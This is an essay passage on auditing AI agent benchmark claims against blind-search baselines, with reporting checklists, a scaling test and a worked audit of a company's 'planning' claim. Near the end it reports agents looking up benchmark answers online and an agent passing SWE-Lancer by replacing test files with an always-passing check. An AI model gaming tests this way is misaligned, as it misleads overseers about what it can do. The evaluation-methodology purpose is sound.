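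These reviews cover benchmarks, so they can't show how often system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, include a floor. Model comparisons have had other gaps. When Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they found that earlier work had tested four or more of their chosen models with the same supporting software on only two of nine benchmarks. Evaluations also rarely reported what the agents cost to run.

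Official guidance is new and voluntary. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft practices for testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July, but it does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's document and to a protocol from METR, a non-profit evaluator.

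Some researchers already report more. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve on published scientific models. The researchers checked their work against Zhu and colleagues' list, reported how much results varied between runs, and compared the agents with a baseline that only tunes hyperparameters. That baseline shows how much improvement ordinary tuning can produce, though it isn't blind. The researchers say the main gap in their reporting is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

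### A minimum report

A reader needs five things to check a score against blind search:

1. The size of the search space N, what it counts, the budget B and the coverage ratio C. If several counts apply, the report should give each of them.
2. The blind searchers that the evaluator ran, with the rule each one followed and anything it knew in advance.
3. Each searcher's score, with the number of independent episodes and a confidence interval.
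4. The resets, retries and submissions that the rules allowed, for both the agent and the searchers.
5. The agent's score at several budgets, next to the searchers' scores at the same budgets.

Retries belong in the report even when the agent's own software makes them. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, treats a leaderboard entry as a whole system that includes the model, its prompt, its tools and its retry logic. Two entries with the same model can therefore have different values of B.

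The simplest way to calculate confidence intervals treats every episode as equally hard. NIST has tested a more detailed method, generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the chance of success from both the language model and the task. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Testing an agent at several step budgets is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or just under $2 each. At that rate, 200 episodes at each of five budgets would cost nearly $2,000, while the blind searchers would cost almost nothing. If the agent isn't told its step limit, an evaluator can save money by running each episode once at the largest budget and counting the goals it had reached by each smaller limit. An agent that is told its limit may search differently when it has fewer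 steps, so it needs separate runs for each budget.

Running the agent on only some of the tasks also saves money, but the fraction needed varies widely. Huang replayed completed results from public leaderboards to find what share of the tasks was usually enough to tell which of two agents had scored higher. It was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for τ-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left too many comparisons unresolved. An evaluator who tests an agent on a sample should compare its score with the searchers' scores on the same sample, because those tasks may be unusually easy or hard for blind search.

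### The scaling test

The scaling test keeps the budget B fixed and enlarges the search space N. Once N exceeds B, a searcher that checks candidates without repeats succeeds with probability B/N, so doubling N halves its score. If an agent uses clues, its score may fall much less.

How much an agent's score falls as the search space grows depends on the clues. Suppose an item is in one of N containers and the budget allows ten checks. One agent works out exactly where the item is in 28% of episodes and searches blindly in the rest, so its success rate is 0.28 + 0.72 × 10/N. Another agent can only narrow the search to a quarter of the containers, which it searches first and which contains the item in 46% of episodes. Both agents find 46% of items when there are 40 containers, but their scores diverge as N increases.

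| Containers | Sweep | Agent that works out the place in 28% of episodes | Agent that favours a quarter of the containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 46% | 46% |
| 80 | 13% | 37% | 23% |
| 160 | 6% | 33% | 12% |
| 320 | 3% | 30% | 6% |

Each time the search space doubles, the sweep and the agent that favours a quarter of the containers both lose half their score, but the agent stays 1.84 times as successful as the sweep. An agent whose score falls as the space grows may therefore still be using clues, and the evaluator has to run the sweep at every size to see the ratio.

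A flat curve can also have causes other than skill:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The new containers never hold the item | Count how often the item is in each part of the space |
| The agent remembers the layouts from training | Generate new layouts |
| The interface reveals the location | Place items at random and remove all clues. A score above the floor then points to a leak |
| The agent makes extra tries outside the budget | Count every call to the environment and every run in a copy of it |
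| The scoring gives credit without a find | Run the do-nothing agent at every size |
| The budget still covers the whole space | Run the sweep at every size |

Enlarging the space can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to search, since the agent may have to walk farther or read a longer list. Bean and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics. Problems in AIME, a contest that bans calculators, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them doesn't predict success with larger numbers. In a search task, running a script that is given the item's location can show how much of an agent's loss comes from travel alone.

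### Auditing a claim

Suppose a company announces that its agent finds 85% of hidden items because it plans its search. The company tested the agent in 200 simulated offices, each with 40 containers and one hidden item. The agent had 60 actions per office, and checking a container took two actions, one to reach it and one to open it. A random agent, run for comparison, found 53% of the items. An auditor could check the claim in seven steps.

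1. **Define the claim.** The auditor takes "plans" to mean that the agent compares possible orders of visits before choosing one. Going straight to the likeliest container doesn't require this.

2. **Count the space and the budget.** Sixty actions allow 30 checks of 40 containers, so C is 0.75. A searcher that opens containers in random order without repeats finds 75% of items, even if some containers hold items more often than others. Against this stronger searcher, the agent's lead shrinks from 32 percentage points to 10, but it is still too large to put down to luck. The agent found 170 of 200 items, which gives a 95% interval of 79% to 89%.

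3. **Count the attempts.** The logs show that whenever the agent failed, its software restarted it in the same office with the item in the same place. The agent made 24 of its 170 finds on these second attempts. On first attempts it found 146 items, or 73%, which is no better than blind search. A no-repeat searcher that also had a second attempt, and remembered the first, would find every item.

4. **Compare scores at several budgets.** The auditor reruns the agent with lower limits and allows one attempt per office. The auditor also writes a script that checks containers in order of how often each type held an item in a separate set of offices. The brackets show 95% intervals, and the other figures come from enough episodes to be accurate to about one percentage point.

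| Searcher | 20 actions | 40 actions | 60 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 22% | 40% | 53% |
| No-repeat random agent | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Usual-places script | 44% | 66% | 84% |
| Company's agent | 46% (39–53%) | 64% (57–70%) | 73% (66–79%) |

With 20 actions, the agent finds nearly twice as many items as the no-repeat searcher, so it must be using some information about where they are. Its lead disappears by 60 actions, and the logs show that it spends many of its later actions reopening containers.

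5. **Find the source of the early lead.** The auditor places items at random and removes all clues. With 20 actions, the agent's score drops to 24%, so the interface probably isn't revealing the location. The auditor then restores the usual placement and doubles the office to 80 containers, with two of each original one. The agent now finds 24% of items, the script 22% and the no-repeat searcher 13%. Both the agent and the script have lost about half their scores, as they would if they knew only which types of container were likely.

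6. **Test planning directly.** The auditor builds a corridor where the likeliest container is a poor first choice. Two containers to the right each have a 15% chance of holding the item, but they are 10 and 11 steps away. Ten containers to the left have a 7% chance each, and they stand one step apart, starting one step from the agent. Each step and each opening uses one action, and the budget is 13. Going right allows two openings and a 30% chance of success. Going left allows six openings and a 42% chance. The agent goes right in 190 of 200 trials, which is what a searcher that ignores travel costs would do.

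7. **Rewrite the claim.** The evidence supports this version: "With 20 actions, the agent finds 46% of items, against 25% for blind search, and about as many as a script that knows the usual places. With 60 actions and one attempt, it does no better than blind search."

The company overclaimed when it credited the agent with planning. But a critic would claim too little by calling the agent a blind searcher after looking only at the results for 60 actions.

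### Objections and replies

A company could object that users care whether the agent finds the item, not how, and the same argument applies to harmful abilities. Suppose a security test has 1,000 possible passwords and allows 800 tries. An agent that tries them in order succeeds 80% of the time without understanding anything, and it would do equally well against a real system with the same weakness.

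The raw success rate matters when deciding whether an agent is useful or dangerous, provided that the real target has as small a search space as the test and allows as many tries. If the real system locks after ten failures, the agent's chance of success falls to 1%. If it has a million possible passwords and allows 800 tries, the chance is 0.08%. The baseline also shows how much the agent adds to the danger. If a short script succeeds as often, the agent adds little for people who can already write one, though it may help people who can't.

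The raw rate can be wrong too. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites through known security flaws. One type of attack makes a database pause, and the benchmark counted any query containing the pause command as a success, whether or not the command ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated agents' success rates by about 33 percentage points.

**Scores below the floor** raise the opposite concern, that the test may have failed to bring out what the model can do (poor elicitation). AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this lowered the scores of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure. Broken tasks can also lower scores. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, changes to live websites had broken 13 of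 46 browser tasks by 2025. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

A low score therefore depends on the prompt, software and test as well as the model. Before concluding that the model can't search, an evaluator should repair broken tasks and try other prompts and memory tools on separate development tasks. The company's agent might do much better with a list of the containers it has opened. The report should disclose any such help. These steps matter most when a developer cites a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

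Beating the baseline doesn't prove that an agent reasoned either, because an agent that has memorised the answers will beat it easily. Kapoor and colleagues checked agents' logs and found some looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the tasks. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could also score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the work, by replacing the test files with a check that always passes.

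New tasks help separate memory from skill. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on newly written questions resembling those in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that hides test data from models before testing, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Hidden data prevents an agent from memorising the answers, but the agent may still have learned where offices usually keep scissors. The evaluator would still need the usual-places script to distinguish that knowledge from planning.
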